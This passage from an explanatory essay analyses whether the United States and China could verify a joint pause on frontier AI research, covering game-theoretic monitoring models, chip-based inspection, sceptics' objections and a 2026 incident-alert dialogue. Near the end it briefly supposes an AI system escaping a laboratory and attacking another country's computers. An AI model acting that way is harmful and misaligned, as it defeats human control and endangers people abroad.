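That figure reflects the model's weakest assumption, which is that a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and with perfect safety. This describes slow and flawless development better than a moratorium. If instead a paused country cannot win at all, and equal countries value the present situation at 0.5 (the value of a joint pause in the first row), a joint pause becomes stable when *C* reaches 2.3 instead of 1.6. But no value of *C* makes it worthwhile to pause alone, because the rival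 runs the risk anyway. The paper's main conclusion still holds, but only for countries that trust or can check each other, and the model leaves out verification.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the American public, and is a poor guide to how Xi or Trump would weigh the danger, which Trump was calling a hoax four months after the paper appeared.

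### Making a promise believable

Even a government that wanted to hold back would have to convince its rival that it was doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could persuade other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this restraint, although it involves no limit on research. Persuading other countries would serve American interests because a government that expected such a threat might attack first.

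A promise is believable if a country that meant to break it would not be willing to make it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost by this test:

| When the country pays | Example | Would a country that planned to cheat pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks the promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if it expected to become too powerful to punish |
| Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making models obey published rules | Yes, because cheating would repay the cost |
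| Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | Yes, for the same reason |
| Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | Only if it expected to gain more than it forfeited |

Their most promising example of a refundable cost is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Plan A would similarly put each country's newest data centres where the other could reach them.

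The sacrifice would have to be very large, because a country with powerful AI might soon regard today's chips as trivial, or take them back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today. Less drastic measures include giving Congress more control over first strikes and appointing officials with a record of caution. These might be enough if rivals were unsure whether AI could ever give one country that much power.

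The same test suggests that a pause before negotiations, which Lifland favours, would be a fairly good signal. A government that secretly meant to win the race would find a pause more painful than one that would settle for a tie, because it would be giving up a lead it planned to use. But Chinese officials would need to be able to check that American laboratories had stopped.

### How monitoring deters cheating

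Gan works out how much checking an agreement needs. Each country faces a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both hold back | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These numbers are assumptions, and Gan says no evidence guides the main values behind them. Survival is worth 1 and control of advanced AI is worth 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, they share control equally, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

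Without monitoring, both countries advance. Suppose that inspectors discover secret programmes at an average rate of *m* a month, and that the other country has *w* months to respond before the cheat overtakes it. The cheat escapes discovery for that long with probability $e^{-mw}$. If inspectors catch it, the other country resumes its own research and both get the racing payoff. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile as long as

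$$1.0 + 2.2\,e^{-mw} \le 2.5$$

To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch only 32 per cent of attempts in time, because a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. With 12 months to respond, an average rate of one discovery every 31 months is enough.

In the example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so both will accept enough monitoring only if the time to respond is at least 6.9 months.

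The time to respond shrinks during the pause. Both countries' models stay as they were, but the stock of chips keeps growing, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap faster. The table gives the leader's position if the follower cheats:

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
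|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspectors. Cooperation holds until month 18.9, or until at least month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Deterrence still works at month 31.8 because the proposed pause lasts 36 months, and research would restart before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

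The dates depend on more than the price of monitoring. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If both countries do equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could then agree only if monitoring became cheaper.

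Deterring a rival from cheating also takes much less monitoring than stopping it from succeeding if it cheats anyway. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, which would do little to reassure a government that doubted its rival's rationality. Cutting that to 10 per cent would reduce each country's payoff at the start of the pause by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

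The threat to resume research has to be believable too. In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, so the leading country would do better to keep waiting than to join a race, even if it caught its rival cheating. Its threat would therefore not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after about six months of joint safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

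### What inspectors can check

Nearly every verification scheme starts with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier developers need it. Chips are also physical objects that only a few factories make, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.

| What an agreement would have to establish | How well inspectors could do it |
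|---|---|
| Declared chips stay where they are | Now, by counting them and installing cameras, if the owner lets inspectors in |
| Chips are where their owner says, without a visit | Poorly, because methods built into the chips are at an early stage |
| Chips serve customers and don't train new models | Probably, with constant physical access; less intrusive equipment needs more work |
| No secret data centres exist | Well for the largest, poorly for small ones |
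| A model lacks a dangerous ability or aim | Poorly |
| Nobody is developing forbidden algorithms | Only through interviews, whistleblowers and spying |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports the entry on counting chips. Alexander expects equipment that monitors what chips are doing to be ready in one to two years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds some approaches workable, but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. Two countries could therefore probably check a limit on frontier training more easily than a limit on military drones.

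Inspection is itself a security risk, because an inspector who can see what a data centre is doing may learn how to build a better model, or help to steal one. Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and effort, and would be higher if it included this risk.

Nuclear arms control began with similar gaps. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's explosions. The two governments later inspected each other's missiles. But unlike missiles, which have few peaceful uses, chips that serve customers can quickly be switched to training a forbidden model.

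Nearly every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, but the two countries could use their control of the chip supply to put similar pressure on countries outside an agreement.

### The sceptics' case

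Sceptics can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. That treaty provided for no inspections, so the Soviet violation is stronger evidence against trusting promises than against verified agreements.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. If China concealed 1.5 per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk attributes to it, it would have the equivalent of up to about 45,000 H100s. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could exceed Plan S's training limit in about 15 hours. The AI Futures Project thinks that a secret project of this size would still need more than a decade to set off an explosion in AI capability. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

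If better algorithms kept tripling training efficiency every year, the hidden 1.5 per cent of China's chips could do as much training in under four years as all of its chips can now. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, one reader therefore wanted to stop researchers from sharing their discoveries. Replies pointed out that Plan A does try to slow work on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Nobody has a good answer to another participant's point that if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

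Other critics have more doubts about the politics than about the inspections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A ignores China's attachment to sovereignty and state power, and assumes that an American president can reorganise the whole industry and bind the country for a decade. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes all computing visible but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. The two governments could agree on every fact about a new model and still disagree about whether it was safe enough to raise the ceiling.

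Agreements also collapse. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Partly because of this risk, Plan A aims to finish the work within a decade or two.

The best reply to the worry about cheating is that inspectors don't have to find every chip. Gan assumes that a cheating country secretly uses its whole research programme, but under Plan A it would have only the chips it had hidden. Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a programme with 1.5 per cent of its former chips would work at about 12 per cent of its former speed. At that speed, the simpler formula for catch-up time implies that a follower that would otherwise draw level in 12 months would need about 26, even if it kept copying the leader at the old rate. A country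 could instead expel the inspectors and use all its chips openly, but its rival would know immediately and could resume its own research.

An agreement between the two countries to restrain research would be fragile, as sceptics argue. If it failed, they would return to the race they are already running, perhaps having gained some years of safety research. It would be worse if one country cheated undetected and gained a decisive lead. The likelihood of that depends mainly on how many chips the inspectors miss and how fast algorithms improve.

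### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but not about limiting research. In New York on 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

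Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the two countries agreed to discuss machines more capable than people. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

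On 10 November, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The next exchange was due that month. A week later it had not yet happened, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is not established whether the exchange later took place or what it produced.

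A warning channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and attacked computers in the other country, a quick explanation might prevent the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Regular talks could also help each government understand what the other fears, which matters if the two are in a security dilemma. Scher and colleagues would begin their staged agreement with measures to build confidence and transparency.

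But the channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and assessing models before deployment would not stop a laboratory from training them or using them internally. A limit on research would require the two governments to declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors and agree on what companies may train. Neither government is known to have offered to do any of these.
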